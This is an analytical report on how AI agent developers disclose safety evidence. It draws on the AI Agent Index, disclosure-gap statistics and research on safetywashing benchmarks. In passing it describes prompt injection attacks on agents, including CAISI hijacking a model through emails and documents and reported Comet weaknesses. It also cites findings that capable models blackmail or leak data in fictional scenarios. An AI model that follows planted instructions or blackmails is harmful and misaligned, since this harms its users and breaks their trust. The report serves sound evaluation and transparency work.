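OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works at L2 to L4 on the five-step autonomy scale. It runs on a hosted virtual computer with a browser and a command line, and OpenAI restricts the command line's network access. The agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Its system card covers compliance with OpenAI's usage policies, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), false statements, fairness, hacking, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests, which lets websites confirm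 where the requests came from.

The researchers still see a problem with it, because people use the same chat window to ask questions and to have the agent act on a website, and they may not expect a given request to have real-world consequences.

Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, works at L4 to L5, the highest autonomy in the Index. It carries out a user's request without stopping for approval, and the user can't easily step in. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no form of containment beyond defences against prompt injection. Perplexity had published research on those defences, but the researchers found no documented method or results for Comet itself, so customers can't tell how often an attack on it succeeds. Security researchers reported several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

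Perplexity hadn't published capability benchmarks for Comet either, so there is no disclosure asymmetry if one counts only measured results. The imbalance comes from what the company says about its products. For example, it has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for someone, and so needn't obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. It had published no measured results for Comet to support this comparison.

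Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze platform to build agents by filling in templates. The person building an agent directs it closely, at L1 to L3, but the finished agent can run at L5, triggered by an event such as a database change. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it, and the researchers found no documented way to stop them.

There is more public information about Breeze than about Comet. Besides its compliance certificates and penetration test, HubSpot documents a protective filter called PurpleLlama. Breeze agents also work mainly on a company's internal data and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. Almost all of this is about protecting data. Customers have to find out for themselves whether a Breeze agent would delete the wrong records after misreading an email. The researchers note that customers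 are also responsible for the guardrails on their particular agent.

### Why companies that build on others' models publish least

OpenAI makes the model inside ChatGPT Agent. Breeze also runs on OpenAI's models, and most developers in the Index rent theirs from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three companies and Microsoft reported on safety most thoroughly and consistently. There are several likely reasons why developers that rent their models report less.

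Agent developers can refer customers to the system card that the laboratory published for the model. In the University of Cambridge release, Leon Staufer, who led the study, says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on top of it. The paper warns that this may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

An agent is also harder to test when no single company controls all of it. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, which the customer can't inspect, and HubSpot supplies the templates and the software that coordinates the work. The customer decides what the agent does and which data it can reach, so HubSpot can't foresee every use. A useful test depends on the agent's tools and autonomy level, which on a business platform aren't settled until the customer chooses them. On nine of the 13 business platforms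 the customer can also choose the model, so a developer that wanted to publish results would have to repeat its tests for each model.

Business customers may also care more about compliance and data security, which these platforms focus on. If nobody asks for prompt injection test results, the developer has little commercial reason to publish them.

OpenAI's products suggest that disclosure depends on the type of product as well as on who makes the model. OpenAI published one of the few system cards for an agent, but it also sells AgentKit, on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers group AgentKit with Zapier and Salesforce as platforms that offer optional guardrails and give little information about built-in protections.

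Owning the model doesn't guarantee disclosure either, since Chinese developers run their own models and most of them still published very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also differ from the rest in their wealth, the scrutiny they face, and their dedicated model-evaluation staff. The Index covers 30 agents, with too few of each kind to separate these influences.

These reasons help explain the lack of evidence, but they excuse some developers more than others. Comet is a finished product, so Perplexity could test it as people use it. HubSpot can't test every agent its customers might build, but it writes the templates and uses only one company's models, so it could test some typical agents and publish the results. Porter's developer could test a finished product too, because it knows exactly which tools Porter has and when Porter asks for approval, even if it knows little about the model.

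Because the agents in the Index rely mostly on three families of models, evaluators can learn something about nearly all of them by testing a handful of models. But a fault in one of those models could also affect many agents at once, and most of their developers have published no test that would reveal it.

### What an empty field means

The most important limit of the Index is that developers may have done safety work that it records as "none found". Staufer and colleagues say that they may have missed internal evaluations and risk management because they relied on public information. The University of Cambridge release is less careful, describing developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that the evidence exists.

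A filled field doesn't prove much either. The entries average 14 words and record that a developer has published something, but nobody graded how good it was. The entry for Claude Code's internal safety results, for instance, refers the reader to a section of a system card. An agent could have all eight safety fields filled and have done badly on every test. The researchers warn that companies could quote the Index selectively to make inadequate safety measures look legitimate.

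The Index's selection of agents favours large companies and well-known products, so smaller developers may be better or worse than its results suggest. It leaves out specialised agents, including those that only write code, even though coding is one of the main uses of agents. It also leaves out AI laboratories' internal agents, which the researchers consider much more opaque. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have underrated developers that publish mainly in other languages.

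The counts are also dated, because they leave out anything developers have published since the end of 2025. Developers had released 24 of the 30 agents, or given them major new abilities, in 2024 and 2025, so some may not have had time to publish much by then. The pattern may well have lasted, and the researchers expect that it won't correct itself. But for judging a particular product in late 2026, its current documents are a better guide than its entry in the Index.

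None of this undermines the main finding, which is about what the public can see. An office manager deciding whether to give Porter a payment card has the same public documents as the researchers and will probably read them less thoroughly.

### The first Index

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and similarly found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do and where to use them, but much less about safety. Developers had published a safety policy for about a fifth of the agents and reported an external safety evaluation for fewer than a tenth.

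By the second edition, half the agents came with a reference to a safety framework. The two editions cover different populations, so this does not show that developers had become more open. The first had broader criteria and included agents built by academic research groups, which seldom have the company-wide safety policies common at the large companies the second favours. Fewer developers answered the researchers' emails the second time, and Staufer and colleagues think this is because the academics, who had been good at replying, were absent.

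The questions changed as well. According to the AI Agent Index website, the researchers kept only nine fields unchanged, adapted 16, added 16 and dropped eight. Measuring progress would require asking the same questions, at both dates, about the agents that appear in both editions. Staufer and colleagues conclude only that both editions show clear shortcomings in transparency about safety, and that new agents are appearing at an increasing rate.

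### Audits of models

Researchers have audited model developers for longer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third in a series that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new questions and scored some companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time.

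The scores cover far more than safety. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. A developer can lose many points on such matters and still publish good safety tests, or do the reverse. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, and xAI and the image generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. But openness about a model evidently doesn't guarantee openness about the agents built with it. IBM's agent platform, watsonx, is one of four products in the AI Agent Index for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent that was running by itself.

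In a narrower audit of safety results alone, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases. Nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all the models, had a result available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

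A safety result is most useful before people start to rely on a model. Someone who chose one of the other 22 models on its first day did so without that result. If the developer had also let people download the model, it couldn't take those copies back after a bad result.

The 3.6% figure may make the problem look worse than it is. Nine companies can hardly have produced 857 flagship models in under six years, so the total probably includes many small or specialised versions, some from years when few developers published safety tests. A count limited to each company's main models since 2025 would be more useful to a buyer. China Economic Review also mentions that companies may have run tests in private, a possibility that applies to the AI Agent Index too.

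The count also does not show that Chinese companies publish less than others, because it covers only Chinese companies. The AI Agent Index suggests that they do, but it includes only five Chinese agents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on their safety practice as well as their openness, described inadequate safety as a global problem. It gave failing grades to three companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe. France's Mistral came last, even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI. The rankings can also change quickly. Since the previous edition, xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing.

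Z.ai was the only Chinese developer in the AI Agent Index with a safety framework, and it is among the nine companies that SemiAnalysis studied. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model, it noted that the company had reported no results of its own on agent security benchmarks.

CAISI therefore ran its own test, in which it tried to hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents, and gave the attacker four malicious tasks. For each combination of channel and task, it used a separate set of trials to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured how often that attack succeeded. Picking the attack in advance imitates a real attacker, who would practise first. Z.ai could have run much the same test before releasing the model, since the attacks were public.

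## Measuring the asymmetry across developers

Audits of public documents show that agent developers publish little safety evidence. Whether they publish less about safety than about capability, and how much less, depends on which counts one compares. Figures from the AI Agent Index can produce a gap of 83 percentage points or 13.

### Two rates and a subtraction

A disclosure rate is the share of agents for which the developer has published a particular item. Disclosure asymmetry is then a simple subtraction:

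gap = share of agents with a capability item − share of agents with a safety item

The counts come from the revised paper on the Index, *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Developers advertise a use for all 30 agents but have published results of their own safety tests for only five (17%), a gap of 83 points. They have published capability benchmarks for nine agents (30%), so the gap between benchmarks and safety results is 13 points.

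The 83-point gap compares marketing claims with test results. Perplexity advertises its browser for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries", according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry. Writing that line takes little work, whereas a prompt injection test requires engineers, a set of attacks, and a willingness to publish results that may be embarrassing. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if companies cared equally about capability and safety. Benchmarks and safety tests are both measurements, so the 13-point gap is a fairer guide to whether developers favour capability when they publish results.

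Other pairings give other answers.

| Capability item (agents) | Safety item (agents) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised use (30) | Developer's own safety results (5) | 83 |
| Advertised use (30) | Safety framework (15) | 50 |
| Advertised use (30) | Compliance standard (25) | 17 |
| Capability benchmark (9) | Developer's own safety results (5) | 13 |
| Capability benchmark (9) | Compliance standard (25) | −53 |

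The figures of 83 points and minus 53 points both accurately reflect the Index, so a critic could quote the first and a publicist the second. In describing the asymmetry as a weaker form of safety washing, Staufer and colleagues mention four agents with their own system cards and nine with capability benchmarks, a gap of 17 points.

The larger gap still matters to customers because they see advertising first. The office manager considering Porter, the invented travel agent, reads "booked while you sleep" long before she looks for a benchmark. The 83-point gap describes how the market looks to her, but it is poor evidence that developers hold back safety results in particular.

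### How much 30 agents can show

With so few agents, a handful of companies could change either rate considerably. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a count reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of agents and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For nine agents out of 30 the interval runs from 17% to 48%, and for five out of 30 from 7% to 34%.

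These ranges make sense only if the 30 agents are treated as a sample of a larger group, such as the prominent agents of the next few years. For these 30 products at the end of 2025, nine and five are exact counts, barring coding mistakes. Staufer and colleagues also chose the agents for their prominence, so the ranges understate the uncertainty about agents in general.

The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the gap is real, because comparing them treats the nine and the five as if they came from separate groups, when they come from the same 30 agents. A large laboratory may publish both kinds of result and a small start-up neither, so only agents with one kind and not the other can show which kind developers prefer to publish.

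McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the agents that have one type of result but not the other. If developers had no preference, each of these agents would be like a fair coin toss between having only a benchmark result and having only a safety result. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For example, if four agents had only a benchmark result and none had only a safety result, the p-value would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.125.

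The test requires two yes-or-no columns covering all 30 agents, one for benchmarks and one for safety results. Staufer and colleagues have put their full annotations on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Even without them, the totals narrow the answer to six possibilities. Nine agents have a benchmark and five have a safety result, so between zero and five agents have both, and those with only a benchmark must outnumber those with only a safety result by four.

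| Both | Only a benchmark | Only a safety result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.42 |

Claude Code's entry has both items, which rules out the bottom row. Every other row is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the like-for-like gap could easily be chance. But 30 agents are too few to detect a difference of this size, so this does not show that developers treat the two subjects equally. At the same rates, 45 agents would be enough if the pattern were as clear as possible, but it would take about 100 if the pattern were mixed, like the eight and four in the table.

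For advertised uses, the totals are enough to determine the p-value. Twenty-five agents have an advertised use but no safety results, and none has safety results but no advertised use, so the p-value is about six in 100 million.

### A measure from research on greenwashing

A disclosure rate counts a trivial item the same as a vital one. A developer could publish ten results about rude language and none about payments. Companies that report on their environmental impact can be selective in a similar way. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured how often they are, using 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

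An earlier working paper by Marquis and Toffel gives the formula:

selective disclosure = (indicators disclosed ÷ relevant indicators) − (damage from disclosed indicators ÷ total damage)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when a company publishes many figures about minor harms and leaves out the serious ones, and negative when it publishes the few figures that matter most.

Marquis and Toffel used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact. Trucost divided each company's revenue among 464 industries and used pollution registries to work out which of more than 700 indicators applied to it, and in what quantities. It then assigned the harm a dollar value, such as $31 per ton of greenhouse gas. A company received credit only for a number that covered its worldwide operations, so admitting that it released arsenic without saying how much didn't count.

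Suppose a company does $300,000 of damage through greenhouse gases and $700,000 through arsenic in rivers. If it publishes only its greenhouse gas figure, it has disclosed half its indicators but 30% of its damage, so it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it publishes only its arsenic figure, it scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. In an example from the working paper, a railway discloses 22 of its 27 pollutants (81%), but these account for only 51% of its damage. The railway looks very open and scores 0.30.

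Under this formula, a company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything. When Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the companies that published nothing, the results barely changed. But the score is useless for rating individual companies unless the amount disclosed appears beside it.

Earlier research had suggested two opposite predictions. More damaging companies might disclose more selectively because they have more to hide, or less selectively because outsiders watch them more closely and they can lose their reputation if caught misleading people. The results favoured the second prediction. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation of the score.

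Scrutiny seems to strengthen this pattern, which was more pronounced in countries with more environmental groups per head, stronger civil liberties, or closer ties to the rest of the world. Environmental groups and civil liberties had no detectable effect on the average company, but they did affect how much damaging companies differed from cleaner ones. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, with an average score of −0.106 against −0.051 for the others.

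The average score across the whole sample was −0.10, so the typical company disclosed somewhat more of its damage than a count of its indicators would suggest. One likely reason is that greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in some industries, and companies often report them. This could also explain part of the main finding. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a strongly negative score without being especially candid. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for industry and company size, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. They also acknowledge that they can't determine motives from their data, and that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent.

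If scrutiny affects agent developers in the same way, the companies that outsiders watch most closely will publish more of what matters. A disclosure score would then partly measure how much attention a company gets.

### Five safety results for two invented agents

To adapt the formula to agents, a rater replaces pollutants with safety results and environmental damage with a judgement of how much each risk matters. Wren and Heron are two hypothetical rivals to Porter. Both read the user's email and book travel with a payment card. Each weight in this table is one risk's share of the harm such an agent might do, and the weights add up to 100.

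| Published result | Weight | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often planted instructions redirect the agent | 40 | No | Yes |
| How often it pays or deletes without approval | 30 | No | Yes |
| How often it carries out a user's harmful request | 15 | Yes | No |
| How often it sends private data to the wrong person | 10 | Yes | No |
| How often it writes something offensive | 5 | Yes | No |
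| **Share of results published** | | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Share of weight published** | | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Selective disclosure** | | +0.30 | −0.30 |

Wren's developer has published three results and Heron's has published two, so Wren's developer is more open by a simple count. But the office manager would learn more from Heron's developer, which has published the results relevant to her inbox and her card. Porter's developer has published none of the five results, so Porter scores zero, as would an agent whose developer had published all five. The share of weight distinguishes these two cases, since it is 0 for Porter and 1 for the other agent.

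This score covers only safety disclosure. To compare it with capability disclosure, a rater can subtract the share of safety weight from the share of capability items published. If the developers of Porter, Wren and Heron had each published four of five capability items, the gaps would be 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10.

The weights are the weakest part of the adaptation. Trucost could draw on academic research into what pollution costs society, but there is no agreed figure for the harm done by a redirected agent, and the right figure depends on what the agent can reach. A company that wanted Wren or Heron to answer the public, without giving it access to payments, might set the weights at 15, 10, 30, 15 and 30, in the order of the table. Wren would then score −0.15 and Heron +0.15, the reverse of the earlier result. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they make the two shares identical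 and give every developer a score of zero.

If one developer publishes everything its rival does and one more result, its share of the weight can't be lower, whatever the weights. When each developer publishes something the other doesn't, as with Wren and Heron, a rater should show the comparison under several sets of weights and claim a difference only if it holds under all of them.

Raters also have to decide which results are relevant to each agent. An agent that can't make payments shouldn't lose credit because its developer never measured unapproved payments. Trucost used a company's industries to decide which indicators applied to it, and a rater could use an agent's tools and permissions to decide which results apply.

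### Errors in the counts

All these calculations rely on somebody deciding whether a developer has published an item, regardless of its quality. Comet gets credit under "risks assessed" just because its safety testing covers prompt injection. A test with ten attacks would count as much as one with ten thousand.

The 30 agents also come from only 22 developers, according to the list on the AI Agent Index website. OpenAI has five agents, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. Companies often set disclosure policy centrally, so agents from the same developer are not independent cases, and counting each agent separately gives a few companies more weight. If the 30 agents contain only as much information as 22 independent ones, the interval for the benchmark rate widens from 17–48% to about 15–51%.

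Counting agents instead of developers can also change the reported share. Staufer and colleagues write that only half of agent developers publish a safety framework, but their figure is 15 of 30 agents. Safety frameworks are company-wide, so all ten agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are probably among the 15. If so, the other five agents come from at most five other companies, and at most eight of the 22 developers (36%) publish a framework.

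The system card for one model, Opus 4.5, fills four of the eight safety fields in the AI Agent Index's entry for *Claude Code*. One of these is the third-party testing field, which cites a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that Anthropic reports in its own card. Of the four agent-specific system cards, Google's is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The website's list of 30 agents doesn't include that name, and Google's entries there are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. Staufer and colleagues presumably credited the card to one of those.

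A stricter rater might reject such evidence, but would have to apply the same standard to capability, since Claude Code's benchmark field also refers to the Opus 4.5 card. Removing only Claude Code's safety results would widen the gap from 13 to 17 points. Removing its benchmark as well would keep the gap at 13 points, with eight benchmarks and four safety results remaining.

The Index lists capability benchmarks and known incidents as safety fields. A developer can therefore fill one safety field with a high score on a task such as booking flights. Outsiders can fill another by reporting incidents, so an agent can look better documented because someone broke into it. Comet has information in four of its eight safety fields, one of them because outsiders, including the browser company Brave, reported weaknesses.

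Leaving out these two fields lowers the share of empty safety fields across the Index only modestly, from 56% (135 of 240) to 51%. This assumes that the benchmark field is empty for 21 agents and the incident field for 22, as the paper's counts imply. The effect on a single agent can be much larger.

A rating can also change with the date of the search. The Index has "none found" for third-party testing of Comet, which was correct based on public information at the end of 2025. But on 20 February 2026, the day the University of Cambridge announced the Index, Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) disclosed that Perplexity had hired the security firm to test the browser before its launch.

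### What changed between versions of the Index

The University of Cambridge's February announcement reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, and the revised paper reports 227. Both describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, so the difference reflects changes in how the researchers coded the documents. At least 29 fields changed, and the number could be higher because some changes may have offset others. For comparison, the researchers' internal review had found discrepancies in 37 fields.

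The ranking of agent types changed as well. In February, browser agents had the most missing safety information, at 64%, followed by business platforms at 63%. In the revision, business platforms have the most, at 66%, and browser agents have 60%. Chat assistants went from 43% to 44%. The number of agents with known incidents rose from five to eight.

Five browser agents with eight safety fields each have 40 fields in total, and no whole number of empty fields out of 40 gives the 64% figure. The February calculation must have used a different total or contained an error, and the announcement doesn't include the counts needed to tell which.

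A single agent can noticeably change the share in such a small group. The website classes an agent called Browser Use as a business platform, but one passage of the revised paper counts it among the browser agents. Moving it to the browser group would put that group's share between 52% and 63%, depending on how many of Browser Use's safety fields are empty.

The revised paper also gives the number of agents with their own system cards as both four and two. A third count, seven agents, covers system cards from the leading laboratories on matters such as catastrophic risk and misuse, whether or not the cards concern the agent itself. Nine agents have capability benchmarks, so the gaps are 17, 23 and 7 percentage points, respectively.

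This choice can even determine whether the gap looks like chance. With two cards, the p-value in the paired test is between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on which agents have both items. With four, it is at least 0.06. A researcher who saw the data first could therefore choose the definition that supported the conclusion they wanted.

The paper reports that 15 agents refer to a safety framework and ten have no framework documentation, which leaves five unexplained. Perhaps their developers publish something that only partly qualifies. If the five counted as having a framework, the gap against advertised uses would fall from 50 percentage points to 33.

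The asymmetry between advertising and test results remains under all of these choices. Even with the most generous count of system cards, 23 of the 30 agents have an advertised use but no card. The like-for-like gap depends much more on which choices are made.

### How firms could write to the score

Once a score affects sales, companies have a reason to improve the score itself. The easiest way to narrow a gap is to publish less about capability. If four of the nine developers removed their benchmark results from the web, the 13-point gap would close, but buyers would know less. A rating should therefore always show the safety rate next to the gap.

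A developer can also publish whatever takes the least work. If every item counts equally, a test for offensive language earns as much credit as a long trial of prompt injection attacks. Weighting the items reduces this incentive, but a company that knows prompt injection is worth 40 points can run one easy test and get all 40. It could also lobby for weights that suit its product.

Trucost requires worldwide figures so that a company can't report only its cleanest factory. An agent developer could do something similar by testing its product in the safest configuration, for example with payments switched off and approval required at every step, and then selling it with other settings. A rater can guard against this by crediting only results from the configuration customers receive by default.

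Vague statements are another easy way to fill a field. "We test extensively for prompt injection" might earn credit under "risks assessed" without reporting any result. Requiring a number would solve this problem, as it did in Trucost's treatment of arsenic. But rules about what a document must contain can't ensure that the underlying test was hard enough, so raters also need to read the tests.

### A protocol for repeating the measurement

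Another team could repeat the measurement with five capability items and five safety items. If two people each coded all 30 agents, they would make 600 judgements in total, fewer than half the number of fields in the Index.

1. Choose the agents by a written rule and set a cutoff date. Record each agent's developer, version, tools and default permissions.
2. Choose the items before reading any company's documents. Match them by kind, so that a benchmark score has a safety test result as its partner and an advertised use has a safety statement. Keep incidents found by outsiders in a separate column.
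3. Define what counts as a published result. A reasonable minimum is a number, the number of attempts behind it, a description of the test, and the version and settings of the agent.
4. Give each item one of five codes: a result for the whole agent, a result for the model alone, a statement without a result, nothing found, or not applicable. Use the same codes for capability and safety.
5. Ask a group that includes buyers and security specialists to set the weights before the coding starts. Publish their reasons, along with at least two other sets of weights that informed people might defend.
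6. Have two people code every item without seeing each other's answers. Report how often they agreed before a third person settles the differences.
7. Save a dated copy of every page. Send each developer its entries, allow at least four weeks outside the main holidays, and record which codes changed as a result.
8. Calculate the disclosure rates, the gap and the 95% intervals. For each matched pair of items, publish how many agents have both, only the capability item, only the safety item, or neither, and run the exact McNemar test on the middle two counts.
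9. Repeat the calculation with developers in place of agents. For the intervals, draw random samples of whole companies, with all their agents, many times over and see how much the gap varies.
10. For each developer, report the share of safety results published, the share of weight published and the difference between them. Mark silent developers as silent, so that nobody mistakes their zero for full disclosure.
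11. Run everything twice more, once counting only results for the whole agent and once accepting results for the model. If the sign of a gap or the order of two developers changes, report that the data don't settle it.
12. Publish the coded file with raw counts as well as percentages. When a later version changes a code, log the old value, the new value and whether the developer's documents or the team's reading of them had changed.

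## When published safety evidence shows little

The developer of Porter, the invented travel agent, could publish all five results that matter for such a product without helping the office manager decide whether to trust it with a payment card.

A test result is informative if safe and unsafe agents would probably get different results. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the agent is unsafe after a pass = odds before × (chance that an unsafe agent passes ÷ chance that a safe agent passes)

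Suppose the office manager thinks that one in five AI travel agents is unsafe, and Porter passes a test that 95% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones would pass. The manager should lower her estimate of the chance that Porter is unsafe only from 20% to 19%. If just 10% of unsafe agents would pass, she should lower it to below 3%, although the developer could announce both results in the same words.

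### Safety scores that rise with capability

A reader learns little from a safety score that mostly repeats what capability scores already show. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues took four steps to measure how often this happens, using models from 2024 and earlier.

1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.
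2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. This main component, PC1, accounted for 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.
3. They used those weights to give each model a single capability score, B · PC1. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model −7.56.
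4. They took each safety benchmark, adjusted it so that a higher score meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares two rankings of the models. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed and near zero if the rankings are unrelated.

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues called correlations under 40% low.

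| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
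| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, though the choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The second model looks better calibrated, although only the first model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

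Results on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, can mislead in a similar way. Scores on its ambiguous questions have a −37.3% correlation with capability. Its creators included a second set of questions with clear answers as a comparison, and scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported results on the second set as a safety measure.

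However, a low or negative correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A model with no knowledge of biology gets an excellent WMDP score, so a developer could also present that lack of knowledge as safety.

### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Most of these benchmarks graded answers, whereas an agent does harm through its actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes.

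Whether R-Judge tracks capability depends on how it is scored. The average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that the model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. For the first nine models, that correlation had been 0.85, so any correlation from a couple of dozen models should be read with some caution.

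A worse problem with R-Judge's official score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The official score is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct because 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69.

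Which models appear safest also depends on the benchmark. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1. It scored 0.32 on InjecAgent, meaning that planted instructions succeeded in about two-thirds of its valid runs. Its developer could publish only the AgentHarm result without stating anything false.

Even the AgentHarm result may not reflect caution. The score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the model completes, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 3% of harmful requests as an agent, so it may have done well on AgentHarm largely because it is a weak agent.

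Wang and colleagues object to using one benchmark as a substitute for the others, but they don't consider the benchmarks invalid, since each tests a different behaviour. Other researchers have found similar disagreement among tests of models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data for nine benchmarks that don't track capability, and found that many had little correlation with one another, apart from three on jailbreaks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks for the same concept did not. The paper doesn't take this to mean that the safety benchmarks are poorly constructed, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

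Later work therefore supports the warning that a safety score may measure something other than safety, but it makes the division of benchmarks into two kinds look less stable. It also suggests that a developer can't solve the problem by picking one benchmark that has a low correlation with capability and calling the result "safety".

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, treats these failures as a general problem of evaluation. It uses "safety washing" to mean that current tests systematically overestimate models' safety, which can happen even when developers don't mislead anyone. The paper distinguishes ordinary distribution shift, where a model meets situations in use that differ from those in the test, from a "structural decoupling" of test results from real behaviour. It proposes five mechanisms behind the overestimation and combines them in the Safety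 Washing Index, a rubric for auditors with four formal design requirements. The evidence for the mechanisms comes from previously published results. The abstract mentions no scores for real developers, so the index is best treated as a proposal until auditors show that they can apply it consistently.

### When capability does make a model safer

A developer accused of presenting capability as safety can reasonably reply that users are safer when a model states fewer falsehoods or books the wrong week less often, even if the improvement comes from greater capability.

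Ren and colleagues accept part of this, writing that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They mainly object to a company presenting an improvement as a special achievement when the same property improves whenever companies train larger models. They also argue that safety researchers could spend their time better on other problems. These objections matter to someone who funds research, but the office manager mostly needs to know how often Porter books the wrong week.

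A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability. Companies that can afford the most capable models can probably afford more safety training too, so benchmark scores and capability could rise together without either causing the other. But base models haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, and their TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability. Differences in safety training therefore probably don't explain most of the correlation for TruthfulQA.

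The reply is much weaker as a defence of safety in general. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models are to dangerous behaviour such as hacking and spreading copies of themselves, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Some weaker models may have avoided blackmail because they missed the opportunity, which would do little to reassure a buyer who wants a competent agent.

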